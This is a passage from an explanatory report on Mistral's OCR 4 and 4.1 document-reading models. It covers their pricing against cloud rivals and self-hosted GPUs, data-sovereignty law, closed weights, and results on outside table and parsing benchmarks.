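Batch mode suits an archive of old contracts, but an app that reads a receipt while its user waits needs ordinary requests, at $4. An accounts department that needs each day's invoices by the next morning could try batch mode first, then send any still in the queue at dawn as ordinary requests. Mistral lists the batch discount only for plain OCR. Document AI uses the same interface, so a batch price of $2.50 seems likely there too.

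### The new features came with a price rise

Plain reading costs twice as much with OCR 4 as with OCR 3, with or without the batch discount, and annotated pages cost $5 instead of $3. Mistral had already doubled the price of plain reading with OCR 3, so it went from $1 to $4 within sixteen months.

Customers who don't need boxes or block types can avoid the latest price increase by using OCR 3, which Mistral AI still lists as generally available at $2. Whether OCR 4 is worth twice the price to them depends on how much more accurately it reads.

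The July update did not change the price. In August 2026, Mistral's *OCR 4.1* listed €3.50 per 1,000 pages and €4.38 with annotation, which are the dollar prices of $4 and $5 converted at about $1.14 to the euro. Mistral's *Pricing* still showed those dollar prices at the end of that month, and they do not appear to have changed since. Mistral scheduled OCR 4.0 for retirement on September 30, so the OCR 4.1 price is now the relevant one.

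Some customers may pay a different rate. Mistral charges 75% above list price on "select APIs" for service guarantees, higher rate limits, better support and control over where it processes data. If OCR is one of them, 1,000 pages cost $7. For documents that customers upload to a library for Mistral's AI agents, OCR costs $3 per 1,000 pages, plus $1 per million tokens for indexing. Mistral doesn't specify in its price list which OCR model reads these documents.

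### One million pages at each list price

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell document reading at several levels, and a comparison with OCR 4 can come out either way depending on the level. The table shows what a firm would pay to process one million pages in a month:

| Service | Plain text | Layout and tables | Customer's own fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR 4.1 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| OCR 4.1, batch | $2,000 | $2,000 | Not listed |
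| Amazon Textract | $1,500 | $15,000 | $15,000 to $40,000 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | About $1,500 | About $10,000 | About $30,000 |
| Google Document AI | $1,500 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The Amazon prices are for its Oregon region and come from AWS's *Amazon Textract pricing*. Google's come from Google Cloud's *Document AI pricing*. Google's Document AI is unrelated to Mistral's field-extraction layer of the same name. The Azure prices are approximate and come from a Microsoft moderator's December 2025 reply in *What is the cost of document intellegence service with form recognizer*. The moderator was answering Naveen Kumar, K Krishna (2025), who couldn't tell whether the service cost $1.50 or $10, and said the price depends on the level. Microsoft's *Accelerate information extraction from documents* also puts layout in the same price class as the ready-made models for invoices and receipts.

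If the firm only wants to search its files by word, OCR 4 is the most expensive choice in the table. Even in batch mode, it costs $500 more than the big cloud services. VentureBeat's claim that OCR 3, at $2, was "dramatically undercutting" many established products was never true for plain text.

OCR 4's Markdown, tables and boxes are closer to what the cloud companies sell as layout and table extraction. For that work, the firm saves $6,000 with Mistral compared with Microsoft or Google, and $11,000 compared with Amazon's standard price. Amazon's newer service, Textract Insights, charges $8.50 per 1,000 pages for extraction, still about twice OCR 4's price. Eden AI, which resells access to document-reading services, labels OCR 4 "best value", and the list prices support that for pages with tables and complex layouts.

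The saving is largest for extracting fields that the customer defines, at about $25,000 compared with Microsoft or Google. Amazon's prices vary widely because it sells this service in more than one way. Its Queries feature answers questions about each page for $15 per 1,000 pages, and AWS's example uses it to extract ten values. The custom option in Textract Insights costs $40 and includes 30 fields. Having Amazon find every label and value on a form, without listing them in advance, costs $50, or $70 with tables and queries.

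Providers often price invoices separately. Amazon charges $10 per 1,000 pages for its ready-made invoice reader, and Microsoft charges about the same. Google charges 10 cents per document of up to ten pages, so a million pages would cost $100,000 as one-page invoices but $10,000 as ten-page invoices. Mistral's Document AI would cost $5,000 in both cases, though the customer has to write the schema.

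A firm processing a million one-page invoices would save $5,000 by using OCR 4 instead of Amazon's service, or half a cent per invoice. One $600 overpayment, from a misread digit like the one in the earlier example, would cancel the saving on 120,000 invoices.

Larger volumes favor the cloud companies a little more. After the first million pages in a month, Amazon's price per 1,000 pages falls from $1.50 to $0.60 for plain text and from $15 to $10 for tables, while Mistral lists one price for any volume. Two million pages of plain text cost $2,100 at Amazon and $8,000 with OCR 4. Google takes 10% off most of its prices for a one-year commitment and 20% for three years.

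Services can also define a page differently. Google counts every 3,000 characters in a Word file, or each tab in an Excel file, as one page, so a firm with mostly office files should compare what each service would charge for a sample of its own files.

Specialist parsers tend to cost more than OCR 4, at least on older figures. At the prices in OmniAI's early 2025 test, a million pages would cost $10,000 with OmniAI's own product and $20,000 with Unstructured's.

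### Renting a GPU for an open-weight parser

Open-weight parsers have no price per page. A company usually rents a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, and pays by the hour:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{pages}}{\text{pages per second}\times 3600}\times\text{hourly price}$$

Rangapur and colleagues tested their own parser, OCRia-1, on a single B200, a high-end Nvidia GPU. Handling 64 requests at once, it processed 10.21 pages per second. At that speed, a million pages would take about 27 hours.

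This is a favorable case. LlamaIndex had not yet released OCRia-1's weights when it published the figure in October 2026, and it had tuned the software heavily, with compressed weights, custom GPU code and a small helper model that drafts text for the main one to check. With eight requests at once, OCRia-1 wrote each reply twice as fast as the next-fastest open-weight parser in the comparison. Half its speed is therefore a reasonable guess for a parser that anyone can download, and a tenth allows for a poor setup. Rental prices vary widely, so the table uses two assumed rates:

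| Pages per second | GPU hours per million pages | Cost at $5 an hour | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (measured) | 27 | $136 | $408 |
| 5.1 | 54 | $272 | $816 |
| 1.0 | 272 | $1,360 | $4,081 |

At the measured speed, the job costs less than OCR 4 in batch mode unless the GPU costs more than $73 an hour. Only the slowest setup at the higher rate costs more than Mistral's standard price.

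These figures assume that the GPU is always busy. If documents arrive throughout the month and someone needs each one promptly, the company has to keep the GPU running all month, or about 730 hours. At $5 an hour that costs $3,650, nearly as much as OCR 4, and the GPU is idle 96% of the time. The company could instead collect the documents and switch the GPU on once a day, but it would then be running its own batch queue.

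The estimate also leaves out staff time. Someone has to install the parser, turn PDFs into images, deal with failed pages and test each new version, possibly without outside support when it breaks. For a million pages, the difference between $136 and $4,000 would pay for about 39 hours of an engineer's time at an assumed $100 an hour. A firm with 50,000 pages a month would pay Mistral only $200, so running its own parser to save money makes little sense. At ten million pages a month, Mistral charges $40,000 and the GPU costs $1,360 at the measured speed, which leaves $38,640 a month for engineering.

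The outputs differ too. OCRia-1 doesn't return bounding boxes, and a company using it needs a second model and more GPU time to fill in fields the company defines itself. A company can also run OCR 4 on its own machines, but Mistral doesn't publish a price for that.

These prices are small compared with the cost of having people check the output. In the earlier review example, checking the flagged words took about 22 hours per 1,000 pages. At an assumed $20 an hour, that is about $440, or 110 times the price of OCR 4. A parser that reduced this work by 1% would save more than OCR 4 costs. For a company that reviews its documents this closely, the most accurate parser is likely to be the cheapest overall, almost regardless of its price per page.

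### The claims from Rogo and Anaqua

Aidan Donohue, a customer quoted in Mistral's launch post, compared OCR 4 with agentic parsers at Rogo and found "equivalent accuracy at roughly 8x lower cost and 17x lower latency" on financial questions.

The cost part of this claim is plausible. If Rogo paid the standard $4 per 1,000 pages, the rivals cost about $32, and systems that may call a large model several times for each page could cost that much. But Donohue didn't name the parsers or their settings, and many parsers have modes at different prices. It is also unclear whether the costs include the language model that answered the questions. Since that model would cost about the same with any parser, including it would shrink the ratio.

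The strength of the "equivalent accuracy" claim depends on the number of questions. With 200 questions and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of several points. To check the claim, an outsider would need the documents and questions, each parser's score and settings, and the bills. The waiting times would have to come from ordinary requests, because a batch job's time depends on the queue.

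Ivan Mihailov of Anaqua, which manages intellectual property deadlines for customers, said that "Mistral OCR" was roughly four times faster per page than the company's existing provider. The quote doesn't include the provider's name, a time in seconds or anything about accuracy. The difference may be due as much to that provider being slow as to Mistral's model being fast. In OmniAI's 2025 test, for example, Mistral's first OCR model was more than four times as fast as GPT-4o but slower than Google Document AI.

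Anyone with access to both services and a few hundred documents could repeat Anaqua's comparison in an afternoon. A fair test would send the same files to both at the same time of day and request the same features. It would time both single pages and a large number of simultaneous requests, since a service that returns one page quickly may still be slow to process a backlog of 10,000 pages. It would also check the extracted text, because a parser that skips half a table will finish sooner.

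## Self-hosting and Mistral's plan for European office paperwork

Enterprise customers can run OCR 4 on their own servers instead of sending documents to an outside service, but they need a contract with Mistral AI, which asks interested companies to contact it. Mistral hasn't released the model's weights for public download.

### What the customer installs

OCR 4 runs in a single container, a package that holds a program and the code libraries and settings it needs. Software on the customer's server starts the container and keeps it separate from other programs. Without a container, an engineer would have to install compatible versions of every part, and a setup that worked on one machine might fail on the next. Engineers have less to connect and update with one container than with the several that some services need.

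Once OCR 4 is running, the customer's programs send pages to an address on the customer's own network instead of Mistral's. The page images, text, boxes and confidence scores can stay on that network, but the container alone doesn't guarantee this, because software inside it can still connect to the internet unless the customer blocks it. Mistral's launch post doesn't mention whether OCR 4 needs such a connection, for example to check a license or count pages for billing, so a customer with an isolated network, such as a defense contractor, would have to ask Mistral.

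Mistral also hasn't published the hardware requirements or the price of self-hosting. The phrase "single container" doesn't indicate what hardware is needed, since a container can hold a model large enough to need several GPUs. Without OCR 4's parameter count, customers can't roughly estimate its memory needs as they could for an open-weight model. For example, a model with four billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 8 GB of memory, plus some working space, which fits on a good desktop graphics card.

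It is also unclear whether self-hosting covers Document AI, the layer that fills in fields the customer defines. The launch post lists self-hosting as a reason to use plain OCR, but not as a reason to use Document AI, which needs a second model. A company that read its invoices locally but sent the text to Mistral to extract the totals would lose most of the privacy benefit of self-hosting.

### Four places to run it

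| Where OCR 4 runs | Who handles the documents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own service | Mistral and any subcontractors | Available |
| Amazon SageMaker or Microsoft Foundry | Amazon or Microsoft | Available |
| Snowflake | Snowflake and the cloud company it runs on | Announced in June 2026, no sign of it in December |
| The customer's servers | The customer | By contract |

Customers who use Mistral's own service send their documents to a French company, but other companies may also handle them. When Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4, its largest general-purpose model, in October 2026, it promised a European deployment that it would operate "end-to-end, independently of other digital service providers and under European law". The launch post for OCR 4 has no such promise. Customers concerned about this can ask which other companies handle their pages.

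Microsoft labels OCR 4 "Direct from Azure" on Microsoft Foundry, its marketplace for AI models. Microsoft says it manages the models with this label itself, under a single license and with no third-party dependencies. The customer's documents therefore go to Microsoft. If a company already keeps its files in Azure, no new party gets access to them, which makes this an easy choice for many IT departments. But using OCR 4 this way doesn't help a company that wants to rely less on American suppliers.

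Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyzes business data, has worked with Mistral since 2024. Mistral wrote in June that OCR 4 was "coming soon" to Snowflake's document parser, but it doesn't seem to have arrived. In early December, *AI_PARSE_DOCUMENT*, the parser's reference page, did not mention Mistral or offer a choice of models. The parser returns coordinates for pictures but not for paragraphs. Snowflake's *Parsing documents with AI_PARSE_DOCUMENT* lists 15 languages that the parser is trained for, compared with Mistral's 170.

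Snowflake's parser may already use an older Mistral model. It names pictures `img-0.jpeg` and gives their corners as `top_left_x` and `bottom_right_y`, exactly as Mistral's does. But Snowflake doesn't identify the models behind the parser, and Mistral's *Snowflake Cortex*, an undated guide, lists only two general-purpose language models. If Snowflake does add OCR 4, two American companies will have the documents, Snowflake and whichever of Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs the data center.

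Self-hosting can also involve an American company. *#1 in Sovereign AI*, Mistral's home page in November 2026, offers to run models on the customer's premises or in the customer's virtual private cloud, an isolated part of a cloud company's data center. If the customer rents that private cloud from Amazon, the customer manages the model but Amazon owns the machines. Buyers with legal concerns about American providers therefore need to know whose machines the model will run on.

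### Data transfers and American disclosure orders

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Personal data includes any information about an identifiable person, such as R. Adler's name and signature on the invoice in the earlier example.

A company may still send such data to the United States if it has a legal mechanism for the transfer. The law firm Bird & Bird describes the two main ones in *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. The European Commission can adopt an adequacy decision under Article 45, which is a finding that protection in another country or sector is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Otherwise, the sender and recipient can sign standard contractual clauses.

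The adequacy decision for the United States covers companies that certify themselves under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The framework is the third such arrangement. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, over American intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Court Upholds the Validity of the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the current framework. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31, as JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* reports.

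Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considers the framework politically fragile even after that ruling. The Commission can also suspend or repeal its decision without a court ruling, as the General Court noted in a passage quoted in IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. So sending invoices to an American service can be legal, but a company that relies on the framework may have to find another legal basis at short notice.

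Choosing a data center in Frankfurt or Dublin can avoid a routine transfer, but American authorities could still order an American provider to hand over documents. The key section of the CLOUD Act of 2018, codified in the U.S. Code as *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider of communication or remote computing services to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

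This section applies existing disclosure obligations to data a provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the section gives them no general right to browse through European files.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although the article still allows transfers on other lawful grounds. An American provider could therefore receive an order that US law requires it to obey but the GDPR may prohibit it from obeying.

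Encryption helps less with cloud OCR than with cloud storage. A company can encrypt its archive before uploading it and keep the key, so the cloud provider can't read the files. But an OCR model normally has to receive readable pages.

Mistral's nationality doesn't completely rule out an American order for its customers' documents, either. The American section applies to "a provider", not just an American one, and US courts can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does business in the US. Mistral has American customers. This doesn't show that an American order could reach documents on Mistral's European servers, but a customer that wants to exclude the possibility would do better to self-host on its own hardware, because then Mistral never has the documents.

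The GDPR doesn't require anyone to self-host, and for ordinary supplier invoices the legal risk may be too small to justify it. The case is much stronger for medical records or a bank's identity checks. Self-hosting also makes the customer responsible for security updates, access rights and data deletion, and a poorly maintained server puts privacy at risk too.

### Why a maker of general models sells OCR

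Mistral has treated document reading as a way to win large organizations as customers since its first OCR model. In March 2025 its chief science officer, Guillaume Lample, called that model a significant step toward wider use of AI in companies that want easier access to their internal documents, according to VentureBeat. Mistral was already planning an on-premises version.

A general-purpose model can't answer questions about a company's contracts if it can't read them, and many are scans or badly structured PDFs. The Next Web points out that reading documents accurately matters more as agents take over from chatbots, since an agent that files a contract has to tell a signature from a subtotal. Mistral can also do well in this market without having the strongest general-purpose model. One Hacker News reader thought its coding models were behind the best American and Chinese ones, but liked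 its OCR.

OCR alone is unlikely to bring in much money by the standards of AI companies. At $4 per 1,000 pages, a customer with ten million pages a month would pay $480,000 a year, and Mistral would need more than 200 customers of that size to earn $100 million a year. OCR makes more sense as a way to draw customers to other products that use the extracted text.

One of these is Search Toolkit, a free, open-source framework for building search systems over a company's own files. Mistral announced it at its AI Now Summit in Paris. The company's *Introducing Search Toolkit* (2026) dates the public preview to May 28, less than four weeks before OCR 4. It can run in a cloud or on a company's own machines. According to Mistral's developer guide, *Search Toolkit*, the framework reads PDF, Word and PowerPoint files through Mistral OCR.

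The toolkit splits the text that OCR 4 returns into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a clerk types a question, the toolkit can search by keywords, by meaning, or both. A keyword search is good at finding an invoice number such as "2026-0417", while a search by meaning can match "amount owed" to "Total due". If OCR 4 misreads the invoice number, the keyword search may miss the invoice.

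Search Toolkit also measures search quality separately from the answer a language model writes afterwards, using measures such as recall, the share of relevant passages the search finds. Measuring the two separately helps a developer work out which step is failing, but it won't normally reveal a misread amount, because a search can find the right passage even if a number in it is wrong.

In August 2026 Mistral added Agentic Search, which lets a model look through the indexed documents in several steps. The model can search for a document, open it, go to a page, read a passage, and look for a pattern in the text. In an example from Mistral's *Agentic Search*, the model finds a table of monthly values for 1953 and adds them to get $44,463 million. The sum is right, but one misread digit in the twelve values would have made it wrong.

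A company that self-hosts OCR 4 can still send its text to Mistral when it creates embeddings for search. The code example in Mistral's *Modular framework for building IR systems*, the download page for Search Toolkit, creates them through Mistral's online service. Anyone who copied it would send every passage to Mistral, even if OCR 4 and the search index ran on the company's own servers. The toolkit lets developers replace this component, but they have to notice that they need to. The example also uses a character splitter with a chunk size of 512, so it doesn't use the block boundaries that Mistral promotes as a strength of OCR 4.

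According to van Gilst (2026), in *Notes from the AI Now Summit by Mistral*, Mistral now sells computing power, models, platforms and consulting, and has a 40-megawatt data center in Paris and another planned in Sweden. Van Gilst, who attended the summit, got the impression that Mistral's selling point against Anthropic and OpenAI was efficient models that customers own and can run on their own premises.

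### Customers, and what they show

Mistral recommends OCR 4 especially for law, financial services and healthcare. It says it tested Search Toolkit in financial services, manufacturing, the public sector, and media and entertainment. The two lists share only financial services, where banks have a lot of paperwork and strict rules about who may see it.

On its home page, Mistral calls itself "#1 in Sovereign AI", meaning AI that an organization controls itself instead of depending on a foreign supplier. It displays the logos of companies including AXA, HSBC, ASML, Ericsson, BMW and TotalEnergies, and says its customers include Europe's three largest banks, NATO and more than 20 national government entities. This is good evidence that large European institutions buy from Mistral, but it provides little information about OCR 4.

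The examples on the page show why. TotalEnergies uses Mistral's technology to explore oil and gas reservoirs, and ASML uses it to identify faults in machine subsystems, neither of which is office paperwork. BNP Paribas comes closer, since it cut customer identity checks, which usually involve many documents, from weeks to days. The European Patent Office cut "transcription" from days to minutes, but that could refer to speech. Mistral doesn't say which model BNP Paribas or the patent office uses. The shipping group CMA CGM, the customer Mistral names for Search Toolkit, uses the product on audio to help journalists detect fake news.

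The launch post for OCR 4 quotes two users, the American companies Rogo and Anaqua. They praise the model's cost and speed, but neither praises its privacy or mentions self-hosting. Mistral also says that unnamed early users are processing invoices, company archives and technical reports.

Several Hacker News readers reported good results with earlier versions. One had digitized handwritten forms, a small share of which needed human correction. Another had processed badly degraded 55-year-old paper files that the established program ABBYY FineReader handled much less well. These comments suggest demand for the kind of work Mistral is seeking, though not necessarily for doing it in Europe or on private servers.

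OCR 4 has become available through more sellers since June, but that doesn't show whether customers are using it. No company appears to have said publicly that it runs OCR 4 on its own servers, though some may well do so, since banks and ministries seldom discuss such systems. Neither the OCR 4 launch post nor the Search Toolkit announcement includes revenue or the number of pages processed, so there is no public measure of whether Mistral's plan for office paperwork is working.

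### The dispute over closed weights

Mistral's offer has clear advantages for a bank or ministry that must keep its documents in-house. One European supplier can provide the parser, the search software, technical support and, if the customer wants it, the data center. With an open-weight parser, the customer has to arrange all of that itself. A support contract also makes it easier to show an auditor who is responsible for a fault.

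Self-hosting could also protect a customer from unwanted updates. Mistral deprecated OCR 4.0 98 days after releasing it, so users of the online service had to plan a move to OCR 4.1 and retest their systems. A company with its own copy might be able to keep the version it had already tested, depending on its contract.

Critics object that a self-hosting customer still depends on Mistral. The promise on Mistral's home page, "We make the models. You keep them", refers to its open-weight models. Mistral classes OCR 4.1 as a "Premier" model and offers no weights on its product page. If Mistral doubled the price again or dropped the product, a self-hosting customer could lose the right to use software that still worked on its own machines.

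Mistral makes a similar argument for open weights. When it introduced Mistral Large 4, it warned that losing access to an AI model during a cyberattack could itself become a security risk, and presented open weights and self-deployment as the protection. An accounts department that relies on an outside provider's model to read its invoices has the same dependence, though losing access would be less serious.

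Mistral doesn't explain in the launch post why it keeps OCR 4 closed. A likely reason is that a small model is easy to run. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, so many customers would pay Mistral to host it even if they could download it for free. Far more of them could run a small parser themselves, and cloud companies could resell it without paying Mistral. This makes commercial sense, but it means Mistral is holding back the kind of model that customers could most easily run themselves.

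Another complaint is that Mistral can hardly sell independence from American technology through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. This seems less serious, because those sales serve customers who have already chosen an American cloud and don't affect customers who self-host. But they do limit the sovereignty claim, since the model's French origin doesn't protect a document on Microsoft's servers.

Open-weight parsers are the strongest competition for Mistral's self-hosting offer, and published benchmark scores for several of them are close to OCR 4's or higher. One Hacker News reader had run thousands of pages through a small version of Infinity-Parser2 "for pennies", and another, who used small Qwen models, noted that some open models run on a laptop. A buyer who insists on a European supplier could also choose LightOn, another French company, whose parsers run locally.

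Open weights also make it easier to choose a parser. A hospital can download an open-weight parser and test it on real patient records without sharing them with anyone. To test OCR 4 on the same records, it would have to send them to an outside service or first arrange a local trial with Mistral. The hospital could start with non-confidential documents, but these may not have the handwriting and poor scans that cause the most errors.

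A contract can reduce a customer's dependence on Mistral without making the weights public. The customer could ask for the right to keep using a tested version for several years, a limit on price increases, and a copy of the model held by a third party in case Mistral stops supporting it. Mistral hasn't published its self-hosting terms, so the customer won't know whether Mistral accepts any of these until negotiations begin.

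## OCR 4.1 and the outside tests, June to November 2026

On the day Mistral released OCR 4, Pulse, which sells a competing parser, ran the model on its own table benchmark. Sid and Ritvik published the result for Pulse on June 25, and OCR 4 placed second. LlamaIndex, which sells a parser called LlamaParse, tested the July update, OCR 4.1, in October and November and ranked it much lower.

### June: second on Pulse's tables

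The benchmark, PulseBench-Tab, has 1,820 tables in nine languages. Pandey, Manchkanti and colleagues (*PulseBench-Tab*, 2026) took the tables from 380 documents, such as financial filings and government reports, and had people transcribe them. Each image shows a single table, so a parser doesn't have to find it on a page. Almost half of the tables have merged cells. Two of the five researchers work for Pulse, two for S&P Global and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

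Their score, T-LAG (table logical adjacency graph), compares pairs of neighboring cells. The scorer lists which cell is to the right of each cell and which is below it, then looks for the same pairs in the parser's output. A pair gets full credit if the text of both cells is right. If a cell's text is wrong, the scorer takes the share of characters that match and raises it to the seventh power, so a cell that is 90% right gets less than half credit. With *S* as the total credit and *E* as the number of pairs in each version of the table:

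$$\text{T-LAG}=\frac{2S}{E_{\text{correct}}+E_{\text{output}}}$$

The invoice table in the earlier example has 12 cells and 17 such pairs. If a parser misreads one digit of "$980.00", six of its seven characters match, which gives a credit of 0.34. The cell belongs to three pairs, so the total credit falls from 17 to about 15 and T-LAG is 0.88. The same mistake scored 0.99 on TEDS, the table measure in OmniDocBench. If the parser drops the delivery row, ten pairs remain and T-LAG is 0.74.

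T-LAG is therefore much stricter about wrong amounts, at least in small tables. The average table in the benchmark has about 54 cells and would still score about 0.97 with the same misread digit.

| System | Kind | T-LAG |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse Ultra 2 | Document parser | 93.5% |
| Mistral OCR 4 | Document parser | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | General-purpose model | 84.9% each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose model | 84.5% |
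| Gemini 3.1 | General-purpose model | 81.5% |
| LlamaParse (Agentic) | Document parser | 79.8% |
| Reducto (Agentic) | Document parser | 79.5% |
| Reducto | Document parser | 71.8% |

Pulse has an interest in ranking itself first but little reason to favor Mistral, so OCR 4's lead over the other rivals is more credible than Pulse's own first place. OCR 4 leads GPT-5.4 Pro by only 1.3 points, and Pulse gives no margin of error.

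Sid and Ritvik attribute OCR 4's deficit to difficult structures such as merged cells and nested headers, but they publish no separate scores for those structures or for individual languages. Scores can vary widely by language. When Pandey and colleagues tested nine other systems, Azure scored 0.85 on Spanish tables and 0.61 on Arabic ones, and Amazon's Textract scored 0.81 and 0.24. A customer with Arabic tables therefore can't tell what to expect from an overall score of 86.2%.

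### July: what changed in OCR 4.1

Bounding boxes for paragraphs arrived with the release of OCR 4 on June 23, according to Mistral AI's changelog, and the company's page for OCR 4.0 also describes them. Accounts of the July update differ on whether the boxes were new. The model page for OCR 4.1 lists them first among its features, which can make them seem new.

Besides the new model, the only change the changelog lists for July 16 is confidence scores for individual blocks. Each block already has a box, so a review screen can now highlight a doubtful paragraph without first matching words to it. No setting returns both block and word scores, so customers have to choose. Mistral doesn't explain how it calculates a block's score. If it averages the word scores, one misread digit could noticeably lower the score of a short line, such as an invoice total, but barely affect that of a long paragraph.

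The changelog doesn't mention any improvement in accuracy, and no outside test compares the two versions under the same conditions. Pulse tested OCR 4.0, and LlamaIndex tested OCR 4.1.

Mistral moved OCR 4.1 from public preview to general availability on August 31. In the six weeks before that, the model names `mistral-ocr-latest` and `mistral-ocr-4` already pointed to the preview. Customers who chose `mistral-ocr-4` thinking it was a fixed version therefore got the new model. Only `mistral-ocr-4-0` still pointed to the old one.

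Mistral deprecated OCR 4.0 on September 29 and set its retirement for the next day. Unless Mistral had warned OCR customers separately, they had one day to switch. Mistral also deprecated GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it offers, on September 29, but set that model's retirement for October 31.

### October: strong on text, weak on tables

In October, Rangapur and colleagues at LlamaIndex compared OCR 4.1 with eight other models, including OCRia-1, the parser they were introducing. Their main test was ParseBench, a benchmark that LlamaIndex itself built from business documents such as insurance and financial filings. For text, formatting and charts, the score is the share of page-specific checks that a model's output passes. A separate measure compares the structure and records of tables. These are some of the results:

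| Model | Text | Tables | Charts | Formatting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRia-1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| LightOnOCR-3-4B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Chandra 2 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| dots.mocr | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

OCR 4.1 tied for first on text and came third on formatting, but it was second to last on tables. It ranked fifth of nine overall.

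The comparison favors OCRia-1 in two ways. Rangapur and colleagues left out ParseBench's fifth category, which tests locating content on the page, because OCRia-1, unlike OCR 4, doesn't return bounding boxes. They also trained OCRia-1 with rewards that copy some of ParseBench's measures, including the one for tables, which probably raised its ParseBench score more than its general accuracy.

Results on another group's benchmark support that suspicion. On *fr-bench-pdf2md*, a set of 721 difficult French pages with 2,318 pass-or-fail tests, OCRia-1 passed 72.1% and LightOnOCR-3-4B 71.4%. OCRia-1 led by less than one point, compared with twelve on ParseBench.

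OCR 4.1 passed 54.1% of the French tests and came seventh of the nine models, a disappointing result for a French company's product. It did fairly well on pages with several columns (73.3%) and badly on forms (39.4%) and handwriting (11.5%). Handwriting was hard for all the models, but LightOnOCR-3-4B reached 41.2%. OCR 4.1 came last on tiny text with 57.4%, although it had scored 91.2 on tiny text in olmOCR-bench, whose pages are in English. Rangapur and colleagues gave every model images of the French pages at the same resolution, which may have suited some models better than others.

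### Two scores on the same tables

Rangapur and colleagues also ran OCR 4.1 on PulseBench-Tab, where it scored 0.75. Pulse had reported 0.862 for OCR 4 on the same 1,820 tables. OCRia-1 came first in LlamaIndex's comparison with 0.84, so OCR 4.1 would have beaten it with the score Pulse reported for OCR 4.

Tables that a parser fails to return can't easily explain the gap. PulseBench-Tab leaves them out of the average, so a parser can score higher by failing on hard tables. But for this to raise OCR 4's score from 75 to 86, it would have had to return nothing for about a quarter of the tables, and its average on those tables would otherwise have been only 40. Pulse doesn't report how many tables OCR 4 returned, but in LlamaIndex's run OCR 4.1 produced a usable table 97.7% of the time, more often than any other model except OCRia-1.

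This rule also makes OCR 4.1 look worse compared with some of the open-weight models. For example, dots.mocr scored 0.82 but returned only 88.7% of the tables. If missing tables counted as zero, dots.mocr and OCR 4.1 would both score about 0.73.

The table format is a more likely cause. OCR 4.1 returns tables as Markdown unless the customer asks for HTML, and Markdown can't represent merged cells. If the heading "2025" spans two columns, "Sales" and "Costs", Markdown would usually put "2025" above "Sales" and leave an empty cell above "Costs", so the scorer would no longer find "2025" directly above "Costs". In a three-by-three table, this reduces T-LAG to 0.87 even if every character is right.

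Rangapur and colleagues converted Markdown tables to HTML before scoring them, but conversion can't restore merged cells that were lost in the Markdown. They don't specify which format they requested from Mistral, and neither does Pulse. Almost half of the tables have merged cells, so requesting the wrong format could lower Mistral's score by several points, though probably not all eleven.

Other differences may have contributed. LlamaIndex reduced the longest side of large images to 2,560 pixels, which makes small print harder to read in a table with hundreds of cells. It also scored only the largest table in each output, so a parser that split one table in two lost credit for the smaller part. OCR 4.1 may also be worse at tables than OCR 4.0.

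The published results aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Mistral's is the only model family that both companies ran on PulseBench-Tab, so there are no other shared results to show whether LlamaIndex's method gives lower scores in general. Anyone can still run OCR 4.1 on the public tables in both formats to see how much the format matters. But OCR 4.0 has reached its retirement date on Mistral's own service, so repeating Pulse's test there may no longer be possible.

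### November: a benchmark that weighs errors by their harm

LlamaIndex published a larger benchmark in November. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 system configurations on 4,317 pages from 2,645 documents. It scored text, formatting, tables, charts, forms, and visual grounding (locating content on the page).

Most benchmarks treat a wrong digit like any other wrong character. Doulcet and colleagues instead sort errors by severity. A critical error, which could mislead a reader, must lower the score by at least ten points out of 100. A major error, such as a visibly missing value, must lower it by at least five, and a minor error by at least one. A harmless change of format should not lower it at all.

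One example is a short insurance notice. If a parser swaps two paragraphs but keeps all the words, it scores 95. If it changes "30 days" to "60 days", it scores 83.2, although only one character is wrong. The final score is the lower of a recovery score, which measures how much of the content the parser recovered, and a cap that falls with each serious error. For the changed number, the recovery score was 83.2 and the cap was 90. On a long page, a single wrong number would hardly affect the recovery score, so the cap would set the final score.

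Doulcet and colleagues acknowledge that the severity levels are LlamaIndex's own judgment. They inserted errors into correct outputs and found that their measures followed these levels better than any existing measure, including T-LAG for tables. But they had developed the measures on the same test cases, so the result mainly shows that the scoring works as LlamaIndex intended.

OCR 4.1 scored 67.8 overall and came 17th of 19 configurations of commercial parsers. Its separate scores show why:

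| Category | OCR 4.1 | LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | Azure (layout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 85.1 | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| Formatting | 82.0 | 91.9 | 77.9 |
| Tables | 81.8 | 87.2 | 77.6 |
| Charts | 1.2 | 73.1 | 1.5 |
| Locating content | 81.8 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
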